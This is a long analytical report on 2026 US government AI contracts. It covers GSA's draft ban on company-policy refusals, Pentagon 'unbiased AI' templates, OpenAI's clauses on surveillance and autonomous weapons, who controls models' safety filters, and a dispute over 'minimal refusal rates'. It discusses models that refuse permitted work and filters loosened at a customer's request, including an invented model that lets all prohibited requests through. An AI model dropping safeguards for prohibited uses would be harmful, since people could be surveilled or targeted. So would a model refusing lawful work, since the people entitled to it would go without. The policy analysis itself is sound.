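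GSA's drafters also addressed models that decline permitted tasks, adding that a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the company's discretionary policies. They specified that this rule did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) concluded that the rule would affect filters and other guardrails that operate while the model is running and go beyond what the law requires. It was less clear how the rule applied to refusals that come from training, since the draft forbade them but did not require the retraining that would remove them.

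Two other provisions of the draft clause would have further weakened a company's usage policy. One gave the clause precedence over any conflicting commercial agreement. The other required "eyes off" handling of government data, so company staff could look at the data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. A company would therefore have had trouble detecting a breach of its policy, and could not have used the contract to act on one it found. However, when an agency placed an order, it could agree with the contractor to revise the paragraph containing the licence and the ban on refusals.

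The licence provoked much discussion among contractors (Venable, 2026), and GSA published a second draft on June 17. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that this draft dropped both the any-lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals. The new licence covered only the purposes and work defined in the contract or order, and only features that the company already sold commercially. Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) also found that GSA had removed the ban on refusals, but Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026) lists "no refusals" among the remaining obligations. Jenner & Block's reading is more credible because it cites the revised paragraph and explains what replaced the old one.

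GSA issued the final text on September 28, and it took effect on October 19.

| Provision | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose | Purposes and work defined in the contract or order | No reported return of the March licence |
| Refusals based on company policy | Forbidden | Ban removed, on the better reading | No reported return of the ban |
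| Conflict with the company's commercial terms | GSA's clause prevails | GSA's clause prevails | GSA's clause prevails |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the company resolves performance issues | Until the company resolves performance issues | At any time |

The final clause probably does not include the March licence. Neither FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* nor MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports its return, which would have been news because it was the most disputed provision. GSA had also moved closer to the industry's position on other points. Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) says the clause now generally applies only when a language model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it.

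Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that the clause still overrides all of a contractor's commercial agreements. A usage policy therefore holds only where it doesn't conflict with the clause. If the June wording on permitted use carried over, an agency could create a conflict by defining an order's purpose to include something the policy forbids. The company would then have to object before accepting the order, because afterwards GSA's clause would prevail.

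The final text does show that the government sees some value in guardrails. A contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that substantially weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints. The model must also include "commercially reasonable means" for the government to oversee it and intervene. Unlike a usage policy, which lets the company supervise the customer, these provisions let the government supervise the model.

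Differences in how GSA and the Pentagon buy may explain why GSA backed down and the Pentagon did not. GSA needs terms that many sellers of ordinary commercial products can accept, and it received more than 75 comments over the summer. The Pentagon negotiates with a few developers one at a time, and most of them had already agreed.

### The Pentagon's "unbiased AI" templates

In October 2026 the Pentagon issued its own standard language on the other demand in Hegseth's paragraph, freedom from ideological tuning. The legal basis is an executive order against "woke AI" and *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), in which the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies to write two principles into new contracts for language models. A model should seek truth, which includes admitting uncertainty, and it should not slant its answers towards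 an ideology.

The Pentagon's guidance turns the principles into contract terms, MeriTalk reports. Three attachments give officials documentation requirements, language for solicitations and provisions for the contract. If a personnel officer asks a model for promotion figures and it adds an unrequested argument about diversity, for example, the Department can send the contractor a written notice of an apparent violation. The contractor then has 15 business days to respond. The guidance treats these provisions as material terms of the contract, and the Department has a contractual basis to act against a company that fails to take the required corrective action. John Tenaglia, who issued the guidance, called compliance with the underlying order and memorandum mandatory but allowed parts of the Department to tailor the language to the complexity and risk of a purchase.

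Under the templates, a contractor may have to hand over its usage policy as part of the documentation, and officials may ask about its content moderation and safeguards. The government then uses the company's rules as evidence when it judges the product. A plain refusal to do a lawful task isn't obviously a violation, since the principles concern the truth and neutrality of a model's output. But an official could argue that the refusal reflects an ideology, and the company would have three weeks to reply.

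GSA had meanwhile removed most of the "unbiased AI" language from its final clause and asked for "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomed the change and said it reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually. But GSA kept a right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, told FedScoop that she didn't know exactly what that phrase meant and worried that officials could use it to shut out companies whose output they disliked. The same worry applies to the Pentagon's notices, where the Department makes the first judgement about what counts as ideology.

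The templates may not apply to the most sensitive work. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the budget office's memorandum excludes "national security systems" managed by the Department. Unless the Department has gone further than the memorandum requires, a model on a classified targeting network falls outside the 15-day procedure, and the limits on its use depend on what the company and the Department negotiated.

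## What OpenAI's published clauses forbid and allow

OpenAI has published more of its negotiated wording than any other company that supplies models for the Pentagon's classified networks. On February 28, 2026, it posted two paragraphs from the agreement it had reached the day before. On March 2 it posted two more sentences, which the parties had just added. OpenAI chose these passages, and the government blacked out parts of the copy it later released, so undisclosed clauses may strengthen or weaken the published ones.

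The first sentence of the published clauses is an "all lawful purposes" clause, which also requires the Department's use to comply with the law, fit operational requirements and follow "well-established safety and oversight protocols". To protect its three red lines, OpenAI relies on the restrictions that come next, the filters it runs, its cloud-only deployment and its cleared staff.

| Red line | Clause meant to carry it | Condition in the clause |
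|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | Bars "unconstrained monitoring" (February) and "domestic surveillance" (March) of U.S. persons | The monitoring must be unconstrained, or the surveillance intentional |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | Bars using the model to "independently direct" them | Law, regulation or Department policy must require human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | Bars using the model to "assume" such decisions | The same authorities must require a human decision-maker's approval |

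OpenAI states its red lines without conditions, but the contract clause for each one includes a condition. OpenAI's example of a high-stakes automated decision is a "social credit" system, which scores people and rewards or punishes them. Suppose the Department wanted a model to score its civilian employees for loyalty and suspend those with the lowest scores. If no law or policy required a person to approve a suspension, the clause wouldn't apply. If a law or policy did require approval, an official could sign the model's list, and the Department could argue that the model had not "assumed" the decision. Other laws might well forbid the scheme, but this clause would add little to those laws.

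The reference to safety and oversight protocols looks like a further limit. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) object in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that no such protocols are established yet and that the military could set its own. A review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, gives their objection some support. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the auditors surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four officials said their project's requirements didn't align with the Pentagon's 2021 tenets for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously once it was in use.

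Those tenets come from a memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that a memo is "not a department instruction". Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But to prove a breach of "well-established" protocols, a company would first have to show which protocols the parties meant.

### The weapons clause and Directive 3000.09

The weapons clause applies only where law, regulation or Department policy "requires human control". As Senator Warren wrote to Hegseth, no law prohibits the Department from using lethal autonomous weapons, so any such requirement must come mainly from the Department's own policy. That policy is DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and replaced with a new version in January 2023.

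The directive's main rule is that developers must design weapons with autonomous functions so that the people who command and operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Department of Defense's summary, a weapon must also have performed well under realistic conditions, and the people who authorise or operate it must follow the law of war. Some autonomous weapons need two reviews by senior officials, but the Deputy Secretary can waive both for urgent military need, as Breaking Defense explains. Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers, in a provision that the policy database AGORA lists as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*.

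The directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, told Breaking Defense (2023). It also doesn't require a person to approve each strike. The directive leaves "appropriate" undefined, and the US government has said the term's meaning can vary with the weapon and the circumstances. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post whose anonymous contributors consulted an expert in national-security law, points out that the institution that wants to use the weapon also decides what is appropriate.

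OpenAI's clause applies only where a rule requires "human control", but the directive requires room for "human judgment". A Department lawyer could argue that an officer who launches a weapon and sets its search area exercises judgment, which is less than control, so the directive never triggers the clause. OpenAI could answer that the parties clearly had this directive in mind, since they cite it in the sentence after the clause, and that courts avoid readings that leave a clause with no effect. OpenAI's answer seems better, but it gives the company only the directive's own standard, which allows some weapons to pick targets without further human input.

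Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used a third term, describing a contractual requirement of "human responsibility" in the use of autonomous weapons. That phrase does not appear in the published clauses. It could mean much less than control, since a commander can be responsible for a weapon's strikes without having looked at any of them beforehand.

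### A directive under revision and a contract without a freeze

The weapons clause depends on a policy that is due to change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year after that. The revision is meant to ensure the adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) suggests the order could lead to a major change in autonomous warfare policy.

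A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the danger of a rushed revision and asked how the Department would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. The update was still pending when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared in late July. The deadline was September 3, and the Department does not appear to have announced a new version since then, though one may exist.

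OpenAI maintains that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Department would have to keep to them even if it later relaxed them. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national-security partnerships, was asked online which words in the contract did this. She replied that "we intended it to mean" the law at the time of signing.

Howard and Versweyveld, writing for the AI lab Answer.AI, argue that the published wording doesn't achieve that intention. A contractual reference to "lawful purposes" or "applicable law" normally means the law in force when the contract is performed. Parties who want the law at signing to govern can add a freezing clause, which is found mainly in international investment agreements. Such clauses would be unnecessary if ordinary references to law already had that effect.

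They support this with Supreme Court cases. In one, a railway gave an injured couple free passes for life in 1871 but stopped honouring them after Congress banned free passes in 1906. The Court ruled in 1911 that the couple could no longer enforce the agreement. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), regulators had promised healthy savings banks favourable accounting treatment if they took over failing ones, and Congress later abolished that treatment. The banks' contracts required them to comply with "all applicable" statutes and regulations. The Court read this as a duty to obey new rules as they took effect, so the clause didn't fix the rules as they stood at signing.

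The railway case is not a close parallel. In that case, a new law forbade what the parties had agreed to, while critics of OpenAI's contract fear that a new policy will permit what the company thought it had ruled out. The case also doesn't stop the Department from promising to do less than the law allows, as Anthropic's two bans required. *Winstar* is closer, but it partly helps OpenAI, because the Court held the government liable for breaking its promises to the banks. The Department could perhaps have made a similar promise to follow the rules of February 2026 or pay damages. Howard and Versweyveld doubt that a clause freezing the rules would hold, because the government is generally not liable for the effect of its public and general acts on its own contracts. In any case, the published text contains no clear promise of this kind.

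OpenAI's best evidence is the date "25 January 2023", which the parties wrote beside the directive's number. Including a date suggests they meant that version, not whichever one was in force. But no other authority in the published text is dated, apart from the years in the names of statutes, such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which only show when Congress passed them. The dated reference is also in a sentence about testing, which states that autonomous systems "must undergo rigorous verification, validation, and testing". The words on human control are in the previous sentence, which refers to "Department policy" without a date.

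At most, then, the date fixes the testing standard at the 2023 version. Howard and Versweyveld think it doesn't even do that, because they read the sentence as a description of the directive rather than a new obligation. The word "must" gives OpenAI a fair argument against them. If the Department issued a new directive that allowed a class of drones to attack without a human decision, OpenAI could argue that the drones' software still needed testing to the 2023 standard, but its argument that the drones still needed human control would be much weaker. Mulligan's statement of intent might help if the Department had shared that intent, but she spoke only for OpenAI.

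Other lawyers reached similar conclusions about the February text. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI pointed out that the Department had promised only to obey the law and to follow its own policy, which it could change "whenever it wants". Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, increasingly thought that the terms were "not substantive restrictions". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, that the words after "all lawful use" were mostly "window dressing".

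If Congress wrote the directive's standard into law, Hegseth could not repeal it as he can the directive. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require the Department to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. However, the word "appropriate" would still let the Department decide how much judgment is enough.

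### From "unconstrained" to "deliberate"

In the February clauses, the Department agreed not to use the system for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". Nearly any official programme has some constraint, such as an approval form or a limit on how long analysts keep the data, so the Department could deny that its monitoring was unconstrained. It could also deny that information anyone can buy was private. The clause ends with "as consistent with these authorities", which ties the ban to existing law.

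Those authorities differ in what they restrict and who can change them. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. The National Security Act of 1947 organises the intelligence agencies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) sets rules for spying in the United States or on Americans, and created a special court to oversee it. Executive Order 12333 governs intelligence work more broadly, including much collection abroad, and a president can amend it without Congress. The clause also cites Department directives that require "a defined foreign intelligence purpose", and the Department can rewrite those directives. The clause's last sentence excludes domestic law enforcement except as allowed by the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the use of the military as a police force.

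The March additions are stronger. The first sentence bars the Department from using the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". A U.S. person is a citizen, a permanent resident or, in surveillance law, certain American companies and groups. The clause therefore covers permanent residents, which press versions of Anthropic's ban left unclear, but it would still not cover a foreign student in Ohio. In the second sentence, the Department accepts that the limit covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

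Neither sentence contains the word "mass", so read literally, they forbid the deliberate surveillance of even one American, which is more than OpenAI's red line covers. They would even forbid a court-approved investigation of a suspected spy, which the Department can hardly have meant to rule out. The first sentence's opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws", probably allows such investigations. But if it does, the Department can use the same phrase to justify other lawful surveillance. OpenAI would then have to show that the parties meant the ban on bought data to apply even where the law permits the purchase. That is a reasonable reading, because the second sentence would otherwise add almost nothing.

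The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave out incidental surveillance. They also make a breach hard to prove, because the evidence of an office's intent is in its own files.

OpenAI also reports that the Department "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use the service without a new agreement. Astral Codex Ten counts nine such agencies in the Department. The affirmation is not in the two sentences that OpenAI quotes, so outsiders don't know whether it is a contract term or only an assurance. A new agreement with the NSA could itself be secret, so outsiders could not infer from the lack of an announcement that the exclusion still held.

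Excluding the intelligence agencies does not rule out intelligence work. The February text has a paragraph on "intelligence activities", and military commands have their own intelligence staffs. Later policy has added few limits on such work. Trump's June memorandum rules out only "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", and *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's assurances on civil liberties as lip service.

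### Bought location data

In the earlier example, an office wants a model to pick out protesters' phones from location records it has bought. According to Astral Codex Ten's contributors, the government can do largely what it likes with data it buys, except for some phone-location data covered by a 2018 Supreme Court decision. That case concerned records that investigators had obtained from phone companies without a warrant, and lawyers disagree about whether the decision also covers records that anyone can buy.

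The February clauses would probably have allowed the job if it was lawful, because the office is looking at particular events and so its monitoring isn't unconstrained. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had warned about this kind of analysis in a CBS interview quoted in The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words*. "That actually isn't illegal," he said. "It was just never useful before the era of AI." Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works part-time for OpenAI, replied that the Department would soon give more details and the company was "not looking for loopholes".

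The March wording addresses most of the criticism. When the office picks out protesters' phones, it is deliberately tracking people with commercially acquired data. The office might claim that it has only device numbers, not names, but the owner of a phone that spends every night at one address is easy to identify. A better argument would be that "consistent with applicable laws" still allows a lawful purchase. On the text alone, OpenAI has the stronger case, and critics who wrote about the February clauses had not seen the March wording.

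It is odd, then, that the Department agreed to these terms. TheZvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts* reports, partly from private sources, that in its last talks with Anthropic the Department insisted on being able to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. If that is right, the Department accepted a limit from OpenAI within days of refusing it from Anthropic. It may have changed its mind after the public row, or its lawyers may think the wording still allows such analysis. The second explanation is worrying for OpenAI, because the two parties would then enter any dispute with different views of what they signed.

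### Americans in foreign intercepts

Suppose an American agency taps an undersea cable to find messages from a foreign armed group and also stores messages from millions of Americans. By Astral Codex Ten's rough account of the law, the agency may not seek out the Americans' messages in bulk, but it may keep those it picks up "incidentally". It may then search them for particular people, though not all at once.

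A military command receives part of this store and wants a model to summarise how the group raises money. The model has to process the Americans' messages along with the rest, and some end up in the summary. Both the February and the March wording allow this, because the command has a foreign intelligence purpose and did not set out to watch Americans.

If the command then asked for a list of every American who had written sympathetically about the group, it would be deliberately monitoring U.S. persons, which the March sentences would forbid on an ordinary reading. The Department could again argue that a search FISA permits is "consistent with applicable laws". The two requests use the same data and model but differ in the command's purpose. A careful official could also get much of the list of Americans by asking a series of narrower questions about foreigners.

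The critics have some reason to distrust official definitions. Astral Codex Ten cites a Director of National Intelligence who denied under oath that the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. The denial made sense only because the government used "collect" to mean the later step of searching the data. The lawyers who apply OpenAI's contract may read "surveillance" just as narrowly.

OpenAI replies that existing law heavily restricts domestic surveillance, that the Department itself considers mass domestic surveillance illegal, and that the company's filters and staff provide further protection. Excluding the NSA also helps, because it keeps the model from the agency best known for this kind of collection. But the exclusion only limits who uses the service, and nothing in the published text prevents a military command from loading data that the NSA has shared with it.

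Mulligan's more general answer to the critics is that people who don't trust the government to interpret laws and contracts honestly have no reason to believe Anthropic's restrictions would have held either. She is right that no wording can stop officials who intend to ignore it. But most breaches would probably come from a lawyer who, in good faith, gives a vague term its most convenient meaning. The Decoder objects that Anthropic wanted explicit exclusions to leave less room for interpretation. A clause such as "no bulk analysis of Americans' messages, however obtained" would at least be harder for that lawyer to read loosely.

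### A target list approved in seconds

A headquarters gives drone footage and intercepts to a model, which returns a list of 60 suspected missile launchers ranked by urgency. An officer approves all 60 in five minutes, spending about five seconds on each. Aircraft then attack them.

The weapons clause doesn't seem to cover software that lists targets for an officer to approve. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets "selected by an operator", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Because the officer pressed the button, an operator selected the targets, at least formally. The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapon systems, according to the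 unofficial copy in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, and the Department could classify list-making software that way. The clause on high-stakes decisions doesn't forbid this use either, since a human decision-maker approved the targets.

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande object to this way of sorting weapons. They observe that the directive defines autonomy by what a system does, yet people apply it mainly to drones and munitions. Software that assigns targets and decides when to strike can make the same lethal choice, so they want the revised directive to cover it. They also want the United States to experiment with autonomy sooner. Their change to the directive would cover software once it could select and engage targets without an operator, so it would not apply to the 60 launchers while an officer still approved each strike, however quickly.

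The Pentagon says publicly that a person is always in control. In *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, an official says the Department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". The same report describes a revision of the military's targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026 without public notice. The doctrine describes a current practice in which humans initiate actions and a future in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says fast-moving wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also notes "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and the need for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

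OpenAI could fairly reply that the launcher strikes don't cross its red line, because it promised that its models would not direct autonomous weapons, and here officers direct ordinary aircraft. Anthropic's terms would probably have allowed the strikes too. TheZvi describes Anthropic's ban as covering autonomous weapons "without a human in the kill chain", and here officers are in that chain. Claude was already supporting the Maven targeting system during the campaign against Iran.

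Five seconds may be enough if analysts spent the morning checking each launcher and the officer is confirming work she knows, but it is far too little if she has seen only the model's ranking. The clauses treat both situations alike because they depend on whether someone must approve, and the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves the Department to distinguish them. The parties could have required the officer to see the evidence for each target and record a reason before approving it, but OpenAI's published text contains no such term.

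## Who controls refusals and filters

OpenAI relies on technical safeguards as well as contract wording to uphold its red lines. The Decoder reports that it negotiated these safeguards in return for accepting "all lawful purposes". The most important is its claim to "retain full discretion over our safety stack". A classifier or a trained refusal can stop a use that a contract clause could only forbid, even if the Department's lawyers have approved it.

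OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack, but that phrase comes from the company's own description of the agreement. The clauses it quotes mention only "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The full agreement may well contain the phrase. The February 27 amendment has a section titled "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it before releasing the document to The Intercept, so outsiders don't know what the contract says about OpenAI's power over the safety stack.

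### What full discretion could mean

A company that controls its safety stack decides how to train the model's refusals. OpenAI says it won't give the Department "guardrails off" or "non-safety trained" models, but it can still choose any point in the wide range between the public version of ChatGPT and a model with no safety training. The company also says it is unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national-security work, but it decides which safeguards are key.

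OpenAI also says it will run and update the classifiers. Before a classifier can run, someone has to define what is prohibited, collect examples and set the threshold for flagging content. On a classified network, many of the realistic examples are secret, so a company may need the Department's help to write a good classifier even if it has every right to write one.

OpenAI's discretion covers "our" safety stack, but an integrator or cloud host may add its own filters. Under the White House budget office's memorandum on unbiased AI, a vendor that didn't develop the model may have to disclose any "classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning, content moderation and filters" it has added, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. Agencies don't have to ask for this disclosure on national security systems, though the memorandum encourages it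 where practicable.

It is less clear who sees the flags. OpenAI promises that safety researchers with security clearances will be "in the loop", which could mean that they see every flag, a sample or only a monthly count. It also doesn't say whether its classifiers block a request or just record it for later review.

A filter can block a request or only flag it for someone to review later. If a commander asks a model to rank targets for a strike in an hour, a flag read next week comes too late. A surveillance programme may run for months, so a reviewer who reads the flags after a week could still stop most of it. Blocking takes effect sooner, but it can also stop a lawful task in an emergency when nobody from the company is available to lift the block. A company with full discretion could block some kinds of request and only record others, and it could change that policy overnight.

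Full discretion is also hard to reconcile with a licence for all lawful purposes. If a classifier blocked a request that the Department's lawyers had cleared, the Department could complain that it had bought all lawful uses and was being denied one. OpenAI could reply that the clause lets the Department make any lawful request but doesn't require the model to fulfil it.

According to TheZvi, both sides in the Anthropic talks cared so much about the "all legal use" wording because they believed it would make it unlawful for a company to design its safety stack to refuse requests that were legal and otherwise safe. TheZvi does not vouch for this view, and the clause for civilian agencies is some evidence against it. The General Services Administration's first draft of that clause contained a licence for any lawful purpose and a separate ban on refusals, which would have been unnecessary if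 the licence already prohibited them. Still, a company that accepts such a licence would be wise to get its control over filters in writing, and OpenAI presents its discretion as part of the agreement.

OpenAI has discretion over its filters but no duty to keep them strict, so it could loosen them to please a large customer without breaking any term it has published. In July 2026 it issued national-security principles that repeat its three red lines. The principles also state that companies like OpenAI should help inform decisions, "not make them alone", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That is a more modest role than "full discretion" suggests.

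### The safeguards on Claude Gov

Anthropic had a working safety stack on classified networks before OpenAI did. TheZvi, relying partly on private sources, reports that Claude Gov could refuse requests and that separate classifiers could refuse them or flag them for later analysis. Anthropic's forward-deployed engineers, who work alongside the customer to install and adapt the system, could also monitor queries. Claude Gov was not a "helpful only" model, meaning one trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones.

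This account conflicts with OpenAI's claim that other AI companies had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" and relied mainly on usage policies. The claim is partly right about Anthropic, since Claude Gov refused less than the civilian Claude. But Anthropic already had the kinds of safeguards OpenAI was promising. OpenAI also had limited knowledge of Anthropic's terms because, TheZvi reports, it believed antitrust law prevented it from consulting Anthropic and did not do so.

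OpenAI may still have improved on Anthropic's position. TheZvi doesn't know how many of Anthropic's safeguards the contract guaranteed and how many depended on a good working relationship and the company's ability to leave. Assurances about the safety stack and the engineers were among the points under negotiation before the talks failed. If OpenAI got its control in writing, the Department can't withdraw it just because the relationship worsens.

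In early March 2026, TheZvi wrote that nobody had claimed Claude Gov refused a request it should have accepted. Refusals later came up in court, but if that was true in March, the Department was then objecting to what Anthropic might forbid in future, not to how the filters had worked.

### Google's reported filter terms

Google's reported terms give the government much more influence over the filters. *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon for defense works*, an April 2026 Reuters story in Business Standard, cites a report by The Information that Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. The contract reportedly says that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".

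Google's wording on weapons explicitly includes "target selection", which OpenAI's published clause doesn't mention. Google's language is weaker in other respects. Its "should not" is softer than the "shall not" in OpenAI's surveillance clauses. The wording on human oversight can also be read as applying to both weapons and mass surveillance, which would allow mass surveillance as long as somebody supervised it.

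Many outlets repeated these terms, but the evidence for the filter term is thin. The Straits Times' *Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work*, a Bloomberg story, reports that a Google spokesperson confirmed the company had amended its contract and a Pentagon official confirmed the classified work. A source confirmed the "all lawful use" language to Axios for *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), but Axios relied on The Information for the filter term, and The Information cited one unnamed person. Google has never confirmed the specific terms of its Pentagon work, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*.

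One named person, Alex Turner, has repeated the claim. Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, wrote on X that Google "commits to modify safety filters" when the government asks (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He was publicly criticising his own employer, so he had reason to be careful, but he may not have seen the contract and could have been relying on the same press report. The filter term is probably real, since Google didn't dispute it in its statement to Reuters, but it remains unconfirmed.

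It is also unclear how much the term requires Google to change. Google might only have to raise a threshold after the Department shows that a filter wrongly blocked a hundred supply requests, or it might have to switch off any filter the Department names. Google told Bloomberg that the deal included access to its software but no custom work or model development. If so, the Department gets commercial models with the refusals Google trained into them, and the adjustments affect only the filters around them. Ordinary developers can already loosen some of Gemini's filters, according to Google's documentation, so this part of the deal may be less unusual than it sounds.

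The Department has a good reason to want such a term, because it knows which blocked requests were urgent and the supplier usually doesn't. But if the government can also have the filters loosened for uses that the contract says the system "should not be used for", Google reportedly has no veto to stop those uses.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic's Claude Gov | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | OpenAI trains them and rules out models without safety training | Anthropic trained them to refuse less than civilian Claude | Commercial models, with no custom development |
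| Filters | OpenAI runs and updates them | Separate classifiers in Anthropic's safety stack | Google must help adjust them on request |
| Effect of a flag | Not stated | Refuses the request or marks it for later analysis | Not reported |
| Basis | OpenAI's own account | TheZvi, partly from private sources, and Anthropic | Google on the models, one unnamed person on the filters |

### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

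The Department also wanted OpenAI's models to refuse less. In a records lawsuit, the government released P00003, an updated version of OpenAI's two-year prototype agreement. The Intercept reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's deliverables under the document include "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". The document defines mission models as OpenAI models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The released text doesn't describe the problem sets or the requests that the models should stop refusing.

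OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 in a separate document that it and the government signed on February 6, 2026. Together, the two documents suggest that OpenAI accepted the definition, but OpenAI denies this. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the released P00003 appeared to be an earlier draft the Department had proposed. "We rejected that language," he said, adding that the Department agreed to remove it before the parties signed.

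The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. The government changed its account several times. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that this P00003 was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard the confirmation because the Department needed more time to look into it.

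Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, then suggested the document might be a draft but said he wasn't sure what it was. He promised a full explanation, then stopped replying. Days later, the Justice Department lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. The Department does not appear to have released a corrected P00003 since.

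OpenAI is probably right about the signed text. A draft of a contract modification can easily carry the same number as the final version, and the signature page doesn't show which text the parties signed. Evans's denial was also specific enough that a later release could disprove it. Still, it is strange that the Department's records staff and lawyer both treated a draft as the contract. Only the corrected document can settle the question.

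A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". That could be true even if the February 6 version contained the phrase, because the parties signed a newer version on February 27. Evans went further, saying OpenAI "has never agreed" to contract language requiring minimal refusal rates. But he denied only the contract language, so OpenAI could have rejected the phrase and still agreed to build models that refuse less.

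The February 27 version, which covers classified networks, has the same heading about mission models, so OpenAI probably still had to test and refine them. But the government blacked out all the text beneath the heading, so outsiders can't see how the parties now define these models. OpenAI says the Department proposed the original definition.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards on the model being used". She may be right, but a lower refusal rate doesn't prove it. The rate is the share of all requests that a model declines, including those it declines by mistake. For example, a public chatbot might refuse to tell a military doctor how a nerve agent affects the lungs. If the company fixed that mistake, it would lower the refusal rate without removing a useful safeguard.

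In an invented example, three models each receive the same 1,000 requests, of which 990 are permitted and 10 are prohibited. The first model refuses 52 permitted requests and 8 prohibited ones, so its refusal rate is 6%. The second, trained on military examples, refuses 3 permitted requests and 9 prohibited ones, for a rate of 1.2%. It refuses much less often and is also safer. The third has a rate of only 0.2%, but it refuses 2 permitted requests and lets all 10 prohibited ones through.

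The Department's proposed definition would suit the third model best. It asks for minimal refusals but does not require the model to refuse prohibited requests, so Khlaaf's suspicion is reasonable. The Intercept adds that a model would need much looser safeguards before it could help the military spy on, target and kill people. A better definition would have set a maximum refusal rate for permitted tasks and a minimum refusal rate for prohibited ones, and named the test used to measure both.

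A company can also make its model refuse less and rely more on classifiers. The system might be just as safe, or safer, because a company can update a classifier faster than it can retrain a model. But its safety then depends more on the classifiers, so it matters more whether the company or the government controls them.

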